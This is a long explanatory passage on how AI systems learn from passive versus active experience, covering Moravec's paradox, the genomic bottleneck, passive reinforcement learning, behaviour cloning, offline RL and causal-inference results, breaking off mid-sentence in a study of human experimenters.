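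A further objection is that all these people inherited brains whose general layout evolved in ancestors who saw and grasped. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the brains of people born blind respond distinctively to words for living things, much as sighted people's brains do. Inheritance could explain this, but so could a lifetime of hearing people talk about animals differently from how they talk about places.

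The evidence about limbs suggests that what people inherit is flexible. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite studies in which the brain areas that would normally control a missing arm had come to serve neighbouring parts of the body. If genes specified a finished set of controls for the hand, we might expect to find those controls even in people born without hands. Because of the woman with phantom hands, we can't rule out some inherited plan of the body, but most people in these studies seem to have inherited brain tissue that adapts to whatever body it is connected to.

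### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known version of the evolutionary argument in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He began by observing that the computers of his time could play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox, because people find the first set of tasks hard and the second easy.

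Moravec explained this by how long each skill has been evolving. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, so evolution has had little time to improve it. We find walking easy because we inherit excellent machinery for it and are unaware of using it. So how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

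In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador asked how such an inheritance could work. He began with animals that have no time to learn, such as foals, which can walk within hours of birth, and spiders, which hatch ready to hunt. From such examples, he argued that most animal behaviour depends on brain wiring that the genome helps to lay down before birth, rather than on clever learning during life.

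The genome cannot contain a plan of that wiring, however, because it is far too small. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or about 17,000 for every bit of information the genome can hold. Recording which of about 100 billion cells a single synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need some 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome also has to hold the instructions for building the rest of the body.

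The human genome can't list every connection in the brain because our brains are so large. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome could hold a complete list of them thousands of times over.

Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. Human genes must specify rules for growing connections, such as "connect to the nearest cells in the next layer", and experience determines most of the details. On this view, evolution supplies a brain that is ready to learn certain things quickly but starts with little detailed knowledge.

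The arithmetic supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The genome's 750 megabytes are too few to list the brain's synapses, but they could hold the text of several hundred long novels, so there is room for a good deal of specific knowledge if it can be stored compactly. Spiders, for example, are born with some specific knowledge. Genes cannot supply knowledge particular to one life, such as the layout of a village or the word for "bear".

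### How evolution compares with training

A language model needs much more data in pretraining than a child does growing up, but Zador thought it unfair to compare pretraining with childhood alone. An artificial network usually starts with random connections inside a general design that engineers chose, so its training has to do the work of both evolution and childhood.

Pretraining also differs from evolution in that it adjusts the connections directly, after every batch of text. Evolution can change only the genome, and what a parent learned during its life does not pass into its genes. Chinchilla, the language model that Lampinen and colleagues tested, has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common way to store them, they take up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much as a human genome. The genome's smaller size limits it to rules that are useful in many different lives, without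 the detailed facts that a model has room to store.

Evolution is more like reinforcement learning than like reading, because our ancestors acted, and the ones whose actions worked had more children. So even a baby who has never moved has inherited something from the actions of billions of ancestors.

### Two opposite conclusions for AI

Some people conclude from this that AI lacks a foundation that every human has. Others conclude that humans are specialists in physical survival, and that an AI system, which never had to escape a predator, need not share our strengths or limits.

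An untrained network does lack the foundation that humans inherit, but training might supply it. Zador's argument suggests that AI systems need a lot of training, because they have to learn what evolution gave us, but it doesn't establish a limit on what they can learn. To establish one, someone would have to show that the training data leave out something that the inherited rules contain.

The small size of the genome also doesn't show that the foundation is easy to find. A twelve-character password is short, but guessing it can take longer than anyone has. Our 750-megabyte genome took evolution an enormous number of lives to reach. Engineers may find a quicker way, or different rules that work as well, but they can't work out from the genome's size how long that will take.

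The claim that humans are specialists explains why a pocket calculator can beat us at long division, but it explains less about the rest of human thought. People learn to read, do algebra and write computer programs, all of which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. We must therefore have inherited some very general ability to learn. If Pezzulo and colleagues are right that abstract thought reuses the brain's systems for navigation, those systems may be part of that ability, in which case a machine without them would need a substitute.

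The supply of records may matter more than the age of a skill, which is Moravec's explanation for how hard the skill is to automate. Seeing is far older than language, yet programs learned to label photographs before they learned to write fluent essays, the opposite of what we would expect if age decided the difficulty. The internet holds billions of photographs and an immense amount of text, but hardly any recordings of what fingertips feel as they tie a shoelace. This shortage would help to explain, without any appeal to evolution, why robots still lag behind chatbots. The two explanations are hard to separate, because we rarely write down what our inherited abilities let us do without noticing.

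The two conclusions can each be true of different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. A system that folds laundry might need a good substitute for what evolution gave humans, while one that checks proofs might need very little of it.

AI trained on human text may not start from nothing. If Taniguchi and colleagues are right that language encodes a collective world model, people with evolved brains as well as working bodies built that model. They already divided the world into objects, animals, people and causes, so their text should contain some of what evolution supplied too. A language model would not have to learn from scratch that a bear is one thing that moves as a whole and has its own aims, because people assume this in nearly every sentence they write about bears.

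The studies of blind people offer some support for this. Through language and their other senses, they gained an understanding of how colour works that Locke thought impossible. They learned less about the colours of particular animals, which their sighted friends had rarely mentioned. But they learned with human brains, while a language model has only the sentences to learn from.

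## Game-playing agents trained on another agent's experience

Software allows a cleaner version of the carousel experiment, because an experimenter can give two learners exactly the same data and rule out boredom. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one with pairs of programs, or agents, that learn to play Atari video games. In each pair, only the active agent chose the moves, but both agents trained on the resulting record, in the same order, using neural networks of the same design. They otherwise differed only in the random numbers their networks started from. The record lists the active agent's moves and the points that followed, so the passive agent can learn what each recorded move led to.

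### How the agents learn

Both agents learn action values. An action value, written Q(s, a), estimates the total points an agent will collect if it makes move a in situation s and then plays as well as it can, with later points counting slightly less. To play, the agent picks the move with the highest value. During training, the active agent also sometimes makes a random move, which gives it some information about moves it would otherwise ignore.

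After each recorded move, training adjusts the network's estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q̄(s′, a*)

Here r is the number of points the move earned, s′ is the situation it led to, a* is the move with the highest estimated value in that situation, and γ is a number just below 1. The bar marks a slightly older copy of the network, used to keep the target from shifting too quickly. Suppose a move earns 10 points and leads to a situation whose best move has an estimated value of 200. With γ = 0.99, the target is 10 + 0.99 × 200 = 208. If the network's current estimate is 150, training pushes it up towards 208.

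Most of that target is itself an estimate. Researchers call learning from one's own estimates bootstrapping. It lets an agent learn from a single move without waiting for the game to end, but an error in one estimate can spread to others.

### The passive agent fails on data that were enough for its partner

Training ran for 200 rounds of a million steps each. After every round, Ostrovski and colleagues tested both agents by having them play on their own, without learning from these games. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent usually did far worse than the active one. Pong was an exception, probably because it has only three moves and the choice between them often makes no difference.

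The two networks gave similar values to the moves the active agent usually made, but agreed much less about the others. After 100 million steps, they preferred, on average, different moves in more than 75 per cent of recorded situations. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

In a second experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally and copied its network. They then stopped training the original, which kept playing, and trained the copy passively on the original's games. The copy started as a skilled player, learning from games played exactly as it would have played them. Yet in all but the easiest games, passive training failed to preserve that skill, and the copy's performance soon collapsed.

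### Why nothing corrects the errors

Suppose moving left is actually worth 100 points and moving right 60. The active network estimates that moving right is worth 55, so the active agent almost always goes left. The passive network, which started from different random numbers, estimates that moving right is worth 120. Because the record contains thousands of moves to the left and hardly any to the right, training brings the passive network's estimate for left close to 100 but barely changes its estimate for right, so the passive agent goes right when it plays.

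If the active agent had made the same mistake, it would have moved right, earned less than expected and lowered its estimate. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions it has overestimated. When it learns by acting, the results correct those estimates. A passive agent has the same tendency, but it acts on its overestimates only during testing, so training doesn't correct them. The experience it trains on contains many corrections, but these are for the active agent's mistakes rather than its own.

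This doesn't yet explain why a skilled copy should get worse, since its estimate for moving right could start at the correct 60. Something must be changing the estimates for moves the agent hardly ever sees.

### Testing three possible causes

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping was to blame by calculating the passive agent's targets with the active network, so that both networks trained towards the same sequence of numbers. The passive network stopped overestimating, but the agent still failed to learn properly in all but the easiest games. They then removed bootstrapping by training a skilled copy to predict the points that actually followed each recorded move. Its predictions for those moves became accurate, but its play still collapsed. Bootstrapping therefore made the problem worse without being its main cause. The result also shows that passive learners can't be judged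 by their error on the record alone, since this one had a low error and played terribly.

Narrow data had a larger effect. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent came closer to matching it. Adding randomness to the game itself, by sometimes repeating the previous move instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference, presumably because it added no new choices to the data. Giving the passive agent a larger store of past play delayed its decline but mostly didn't prevent it. Training it more often on the same data made it worse, so it was not simply undertrained.

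The remaining possible cause was the network's tendency to over-generalise. A table could store a separate number for each move in each situation, but a network uses the same internal numbers for all of them, so adjusting the value of moving left can also change the value of moving right. If the record rarely shows anyone moving right, there is little data to correct that change, which would explain how a skilled copy gets worse.

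To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent reuse some of the active network's five layers and train only the rest. The more layers it reused, the better it played, and when it trained only the last layer, it matched the active agent. They also varied the size of the networks, but the results are largely inconclusive because their main text and appendix contradict each other about whether wider and shallower networks helped.

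In a further experiment, the passive network learned to reproduce all of the active network's action values, including those for moves the active agent had not made. This greatly reduced the gap between the two agents and closed it in some games. The passive agent still did not act during training, which suggests that much of its handicap came from missing information that another agent could supply.

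### How much of its own experience a learner needs

Ostrovski and colleagues also let both agents play, and varied how much of the passive agent's training data came from its own games. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was its own, and vanished when half was. But the passive agent played throughout and filled its own store of data, whatever share of it was used in training, so the experiment did not show that an agent could manage with a tenth of the play.

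Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, later repeated the comparison on 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots, with a more recent system called DreamerV3, which learns a world model from the data and then practises inside the model's predictions. The agents that did not act still generally did worse, even though this system might seem well suited to passive learning, since the way a maze works doesn't depend on who is walking through it.

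The agents that learned without acting did worse because they practised inside a flawed world model. If the model wrongly predicts an easy route through a part of the maze that the record hardly covers, practice will teach the agent to take that route. An active agent then tries the route, and the result corrects the model. In a simple maze, positions along the active agent's final route had typically appeared 650 times in the training data. For two agents that had learned from its record without acting, positions along their final routes had typically appeared about 55 and 37 times, and neither agent reached the goal. Giving such agents the active agent's world model did not always close the performance gap, because they still learned different behaviour inside it.

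When Chen and colleagues let a passive agent collect 10 per cent of its data itself, it generally caught up. A version that collected data only when its predictions went badly wrong needed about 6 per cent on average, and as little as 0.5 per cent on a simplified Space Invaders, where passive training already worked. The 6 per cent understates how much the system interacted with the real environment, because it excludes the four test episodes the system regularly ran there to decide whether to collect data.

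### Copying the moves instead

An agent can avoid misjudging untried moves by using behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's moves without estimating their values. But a small mistake can take the agent into a situation the expert never met. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if the agent has an error rate of ε in situations the expert meets, then over a task of T steps its performance can fall short of the expert's by an amount that grows as T²ε in the worst case. This is because the agent has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that follow.

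Take a program that has learned to steer a car by copying a good driver, and that makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time. Once the car leaves the road, the program meets scenes that it never saw in training, and we assume that it never finds its way back. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The average number of steps that go wrong, counting the slip and everything after it, is

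Σₜ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37, summing from t = 1 to 100.

The same program would lose only about half a step on average over 10 steps and about two over 20, so doubling the task at these lengths nearly quadruples the loss. For the 100-step drive, the worst-case formula gives a loss of 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, which is the whole drive, so it provides no useful guarantee.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a milder case in which a second mistake can cancel the first. The paper's formula for this case gives about 29 wrong steps out of 100.

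They also proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner drives, and the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The learner then retrains on all the data so far and drives again. Its data now includes views from the grass, together with the expert's way back to the road. The extra loss is now at most about uTε, where u is the most the learner can lose from one wrong move if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake immediately, u is 1 and the car loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average.

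To benefit from this guarantee, the learner must keep its error rate down to 1 per cent in the situations it gets itself into, which may be harder than those the expert meets. Its mistakes must also be ones the expert can recover from. If the road runs along a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

### When the penalty for copying disappears

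For more than a decade, researchers commonly took the T² penalty as a reason to prefer interactive training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it depends on assumptions. They studied copying with the loss that language models use in pretraining, the sum of −log p over the expert's moves. They assumed that the learner's network is capable of reproducing the expert exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step. For an expert that always makes the same move in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

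extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the most that a whole run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing moves) the learner is considering, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of the task does not appear, except through R. If every step can earn a point, then R = T and the cost grows in proportion to T, as it does when an expert corrects the learner.

Their proof concerns whole runs. Until the copier first departs from the expert, it reaches only situations that the expert would also have reached, so the expert's record is a fair guide to how likely a departure is. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, longer recordings don't make a departure more likely, and the resulting loss can't exceed R. This is consistent with the calculation for the car, which fixed the error rate at 1 per cent per step. If errors are spread evenly over a run, the proof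 implies that a learner trained on longer recordings should make fewer of them per step.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the copier's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow when the task was to close strings of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert. In all these tests the learner had the same kind of network as the expert, so the first assumption held by design. When the expert is a human driver, there may be no setting of the learner's network that reproduces the driver's behaviour, and the penalty can then return. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that depend on the problem. For example, a learner that can act may visit an informative situation that the expert always avoids.

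Copying is harder when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the errors of simple copiers grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though small disturbances die away by themselves. The recordings do not show which of two physical systems the copier is controlling, and a correction that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. This is a worst case, and the walking figure, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time helps, as does using recordings that cover a wider range of positions.

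### What larger and more varied records have changed

The strongest evidence against a general handicap comes from offline reinforcement learning on larger datasets. In a 2020 study by Agarwal and colleagues, agents learned Atari games well without playing them. Ostrovski and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference between that result and their own. Their passive agent could draw only on the latest million steps at any time, while Agarwal's agents had all 200 million steps from another agent's training, including its poor early play.

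The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes later work in which Kumar and colleagues trained a single network of up to 80 million parameters on recordings of 40 Atari games. The network scored above human level on average, although the recorded play was at 51 per cent of human level by the survey's figures. A passive learner can therefore do much better than the players it learned from, which it could not do by copying alone. It can combine a good opening from one recording with a good ending from another.

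The variety of recorded experience can matter as much as the amount. The survey reports that when Yarats and colleagues recorded agents that explored without pursuing any reward, ordinary learning methods did better on the data than methods designed for passive learning. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that with DreamerV3, passive agents trained on exploratory records generally outperformed the agents that had collected them, while those trained only on records of skilled play did worse. Pure exploration was not enough on the hardest tasks, where most of the recorded behaviour was irrelevant and a mixture of exploring and pursuing the goal could work better.

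Researchers have also changed the algorithms. Ostrovski and colleagues mainly tested a 2016 algorithm that has no protection against overestimating untried moves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes two well-known remedies. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of moves that are missing from the record, and implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating such moves while it learns values. In the earlier example, conservative Q-learning would lower the false 120 for moving right to below the value of moving left. It would also lower the value of an untried move that really was better.

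These results suggest that the 2021 finding is specific to narrow records and algorithms without safeguards. Ostrovski and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, conjecturing that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data unless it has strong safeguards of this kind.

More data does not close every gap, however. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, for long tasks with simulated robots. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, moving many cubes one after another. A network 35 times larger did not master the tasks either. The recordings were probably not the cause, because the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data collected in the same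 way.

Park and colleagues traced much of the failure to bootstrapping, which had been only a secondary cause in the Atari experiments. In a task of 4,096 steps, an estimate at the start depends on a chain of 4,096 further estimates, each of which can add an error. If every target instead counts the actual rewards over 64 steps before relying on an estimate, the chain has only 64 links. Shortening the chain with methods like this substantially improved results on the same data, so the algorithm caused some of the failure that had seemed to come from passive data. Park and colleagues did not test interactive learners on these tasks, and long chains of estimates could also hurt their performance.

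Making networks larger has also been harder here than in language modelling. *TQL* (2026) proposes a way to train large transformers, the type of network behind language models, to estimate action values, and notes that the field lacked a reliable method for this. *Physical AI* (October 2026) concludes that a larger value network does not remove the limits set by the record. Offline methods can generalise from what the record supports, but beyond that they need further assumptions or new evidence, because a larger network adds no recordings of untried moves.

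## Agents that learn how to experiment from recordings of experiments

A record of play doesn't show what would have happened after moves nobody tried. The island's log of barometer readings and storms had a more basic problem, because without days when someone set the barometer by hand, no number of further entries could have shown what caused the storms.

### Why watching often cannot reveal causes

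Take two quantities, X and Y, that each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8. Either of these mechanisms could have produced them:

X causes Y: Y = 0.8X + noise with variance 0.36

Y causes X: X = 0.8Y + noise with variance 0.36

Under the first mechanism, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, as required, and the same calculation gives X a variance of 1 under the second. If everything follows a bell curve, the two mechanisms produce exactly the same data. When X happens to be 2, for example, Y averages 1.6 under both.

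They differ when someone sets X to 2 by hand. If X causes Y, the average of Y moves to 1.6. If Y causes X, or if a hidden third quantity causes both, Y still averages 0.

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns what Y tends to be when X is 2, and doing concerns what Y would be if we set X to 2. Imagining concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Suppose that X causes Y according to the equation Y = 0.8X + noise, and that one day X was 1 and Y was 1.5. The noise that day must have been 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so if X had been 2, Y would have been 1.6 + 0.7 = 2.3. An experiment that measures only averages does not provide this number, because calculating it also requires the equation.

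Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions. One exception is when we know that the noise in every variable has the same variance. An effect then varies more than its cause, so comparing the two variances shows which is which. But we would have to know from some source other than the data that the noise variances are equal.

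As with the islander's log, a record of someone else's interventions can supply what observation leaves out.

### Copying an expert who experiments first

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to experiment from such records. They invented a game with five variables, A to E, linked by random causal arrows. The arrows and their strengths changed with every game. For the first five steps, the player could set any variable to 4 or −4 and see what happened to the others. The player then had to make one named variable as high as possible.

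The recordings came from an expert program that set each variable in turn, starting from a random one, then worked out the best move from the results. The agent learned by behaviour cloning, so it never played during training. Its memory could hold a whole game, so it could look back at the results of its experiments when choosing what to do next.

D never influenced E in the training games, even indirectly, but in the hardest test games, setting D was the best way to raise E. An agent that had memorised which variables usually matter would have ignored D. To do well, an agent had to notice in its own experiments that E changed when it set D, and then use a link it had never seen in the recordings.

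The agent came close to the highest possible reward. A cruder strategy could also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four simple rules. One rule repeated whatever setting had given the target its highest value, another picked the variable that had changed the target most, and the other two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the best strategy significantly more closely than they matched any of these rules.

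The agent needed varied recordings, as the game-playing agents did. The original training games used 1,277 different patterns of arrows. With 428 patterns, the agent handled new links less well, and with 195 it did poorly and got worse as training continued. It was better at handling changes in how the variables combined. Agents trained on purely linear games still earned over 75 per cent of the best possible reward when the test games were non-linear.

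Testing every variable becomes impractical as their number grows, so Lampinen and colleagues also made a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any one game. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. The researchers kept some sets of five out of the recordings and tested the agent on them. It quickly learned from its training to set each relevant variable once, leave the others alone, and then use the results to pursue its goal. Rules based on correlation did very badly in this version, partly because an irrelevant variable can easily correlate with the target by chance in so few trials.

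### What the experiment refutes

These results show that passive training can teach an agent a strategy for discovering and using causes. The strategy worked on causal links that were missing from the recordings.

These results do not refute the claim that someone must intervene to discover new causal facts. The expert had to intervene to make the recordings, and the agent had to intervene to learn about each new set of causal arrows. Lampinen and colleagues checked this by removing the experiments from both training and testing. Some agents went straight to the goal, while others first watched the variables change by themselves. Both kinds did much worse than agents that could experiment, although the agents that watched did better than those that went straight to the goal.

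Nobody tested an agent that watched someone else experiment on the new system. Because the expert's routine was to set every variable once, such an agent would have received much the same information as one that did the experiments itself. The comparison shows that the agent needed data from interventions on the new system, but not that it had to intervene itself. Running its own experiments matters more when the best next test depends on what the learner is unsure about than when a helper can run a standard set of tests.

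The games were also much simpler than most scientific problems. They had a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and for each variable the agent had exactly one input and one pair of controls. A scientist often has to work out what the variables are before testing any of them.

### What explanations add

In another set of games, the agent saw an image of a room containing objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these properties, but it wasn't told which property. For three rounds, it could use a magic wand to change an object. For example, it could turn one of several white squares pink and pick it up to find out whether colour determined the reward. In a final round without the wand, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, so the agent had to rely on what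 it had learned from its experiments.

During training, the agents also learned to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that shape mattered and this object was the only square. With these explanations, they learned the game well from recordings and could play it with new combinations of features. Without the explanations, agents learned much less readily, even though the recorded expert played in the same way.

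Explanations could even determine what agents learned from ambiguous rewards. Lampinen and colleagues made recordings in which the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, while those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

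Pearl objected to systems that make no reference to the world outside their data, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could supply this reference. The result also shows how much a passive learner depends on its source. The agents followed whichever explanation they had learned, so a false one would presumably have misled them just as effectively.

The researchers then turned the wand game into text for the language model Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict text. They gave it four complete example games to read before it played. If colour or shape mattered in all four examples, texture mattered in the test game. Chinchilla chose from a list of options at each step and could write explanations and reasoning between steps.

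It generalised to the property that had never mattered in the examples only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it did so most reliably when they included both. The examples also had to be good. The researchers tried ten sets for each condition and kept the one that worked best on games with the two familiar properties.

Chinchilla did far worse on texture if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer. This expert always tried colour, then shape, then texture, so when texture was never the answer in the examples, they never showed the expert testing texture or failing twice in a row. Chinchilla could apply an experimental procedure to a case missing from the examples, but it had not invented the procedure, and its performance could drop when the examples left out a step.

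### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

The expert in the five-variable game started each game knowing no more about the arrows than the agent that copied it. But recorded experts often know something that isn't in the recording, and copying them can then go wrong in a different way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, so every recording shows the expert opening a box and finding the prize.

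A system trained on these recordings correctly learns that whenever someone opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. Now the system has to choose a box itself, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it then treats its own choice like an expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is there:

P(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The upper line is correct for someone watching the expert. A system making an uninformed choice should use the lower one, and Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of using the upper one a self-delusion.

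The system can cling to this mistake even after a bad result. In their longer example, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, pulling each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose that the copying agent pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It started with a 20 per cent belief that arm 3 was the best. If it counts its own pull as evidence, its new belief is

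(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33 per cent.

The failure has made it more confident. If it counts only the result, its belief falls, as it should:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 8 per cent.

Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 pulls for each method. The agent that counted its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. The other agent explored more and was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the calculation above explains it.

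The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, so that it learns from their effects but not from the fact that it chose them. During training, the agent chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done. Training makes the agent more likely to give the expert's answer, but the game continues from the agent's own action. This resembles DAgger, in which an expert corrects a learner as it drives. DAgger is meant to stop small copying errors from compounding, whereas the self-delusion would remain even if the agent copied perfectly and had unlimited recordings.

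The remedy needs a live expert, because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the agent chooses something the recorded expert did not. Borrowing the rest of the game from another recording does not help, because the prize may have been in a different box that time. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded this as an open problem and argued that a solution would need assumptions about what the experts might have known.

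The agents in the five-variable game avoided the problem because the expert started experimenting before it knew anything about the arrows. Its early choices therefore didn't depend on anything hidden from the agents, and by the time it pursued the goal, they could see everything its decision depended on. So recordings of people finding something out may be safer to copy than recordings of people who already know the answer.

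Language models face a version of the prize-and-frog problem whenever they continue from their own words. Ortega and colleagues imagine an assistant in a fast-food restaurant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own statement as evidence that they are. A person who says cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen it. The effect should be small when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear, because little information is then hidden from the model.

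### Does a capable agent need a causal model?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that might seem to support the case for learning by acting. Each shows that an agent that performs well across many situations must have a certain kind of knowledge.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff, U, that depends on the decision and on the state of its environment. They then change the environment by an intervention σ, such as fixing a variable or shifting its value. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice afterwards. Suppose that for every such intervention, including random mixtures of them, its average payoff falls short of the best possible by no more than δ:

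E[U | agent, σ] ≥ E[U | best policy, σ] − δ

Then anyone who knows the agent's decisions under all these changes, along with how the payoff works, can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The model gives the probability of each variable's value, v, given its direct causes, with an error that depends on δ:

|P′(v | causes) − P(v | causes)| ≤ γ(δ)

γ(0) = 0, and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. A perfect agent therefore reveals an exact model of everything that affects its payoff, while the model revealed by a slightly imperfect agent may leave out weak causal links.

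The theorem assumes that each variable has a finite number of values, that the model includes all common causes, that the agent's decision does not change the environment, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The theorem fails in some finely balanced environments, but these are vanishingly rare among all possible ones.

The island with the barometer shows how the reconstruction works. A forecaster there must say "storm" or "no storm" each day. She sees no instruments, but someone tells her about any interference with the weather. Storms follow 24 per cent of days, so she normally says "no storm". If a magician forces a storm with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, the chance of a storm is q + (1 − q) × 0.24, which passes one half when q is about 0.34. A perfect forecaster changes her answer at that point, and anyone who sees the value of q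 at which she switches can calculate the 24 per cent from it.

If the magician also pushes the barometer's needle down, she still changes her answer at 0.34, because the needle has no effect on the weather. If he lowers the air pressure, she says "storm" straight away. Storms then have an 80 per cent chance, assuming the needle normally follows the pressure exactly, so she returns to "no storm" only if he also cancels storms with a probability above 0.375. These switching points show that pressure causes storms and the needle does not.

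None of this depends on how the forecaster learned, whether by doing experiments or by reading a log that marked the days when someone had moved the needle. Richens and Everitt state that their conclusion holds however the agent was trained.

Under the theorem, however, an agent that learns passively cannot learn a causal model that its training data and built-in assumptions leave undetermined. If it has only observed X and Y with their correlation of 0.8, it cannot be sure of making good decisions after someone sets X by hand. It might be able to if its data included experiments.

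Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that does change its environment and has to achieve goals made up of several steps. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its rules stay the same. The agent has at least two possible actions, and can get from any state to any other. Suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For n greater than 1, its choices then determine an estimate, P̂, of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

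|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an outcome has a probability of one half and the agent has δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. So an agent that succeeds at longer goals must contain a more accurate model.

The proof obtains the estimate from the agent's choice between two goals. Suppose that a worn key opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The agent must commit either to opening the door more than r times in 100 attempts or to opening it at most r times. When r is small, a capable agent chooses the first goal. It switches to the second when r reaches about 70, and the value of r at which it switches shows how often the key works.

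An agent whose goals concern only the next moment does not need such a model. It may need to know which key is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

This theorem doesn't require the agent to learn by acting either. In the accompanying experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents' own choices didn't influence these records. Agents trained on longer records could achieve longer goals, and the researchers could recover a more accurate world model from these agents. They could do this even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The records contained actions and their effects, so they were a long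 series of experiments that something else had carried out.

The theorems also concern different kinds of knowledge. A model can predict what each action leads to without representing whether one part of a scene causes another at the same moment. An agent can pursue many goals without this knowledge, but may need it if someone changes how the environment works. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

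Both theorems show what information an agent's behaviour contains, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues expect some learning by acting to be necessary where nobody can learn a good enough model beforehand. This is a reason to expect acting to be useful in practice, but the theorem does not prove that it is.

### Can people and language models choose good experiments?

People learn more from experiments they choose than from watching someone else do the same experiments. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults a machine and four objects, some of which could switch it on. In one version, any one of these special objects was enough, and in the other, the machine needed all of them together. One group of 102 people chose which combinations to test. Each person in a second group of 102 watched the tests and results of one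 person from the first group.

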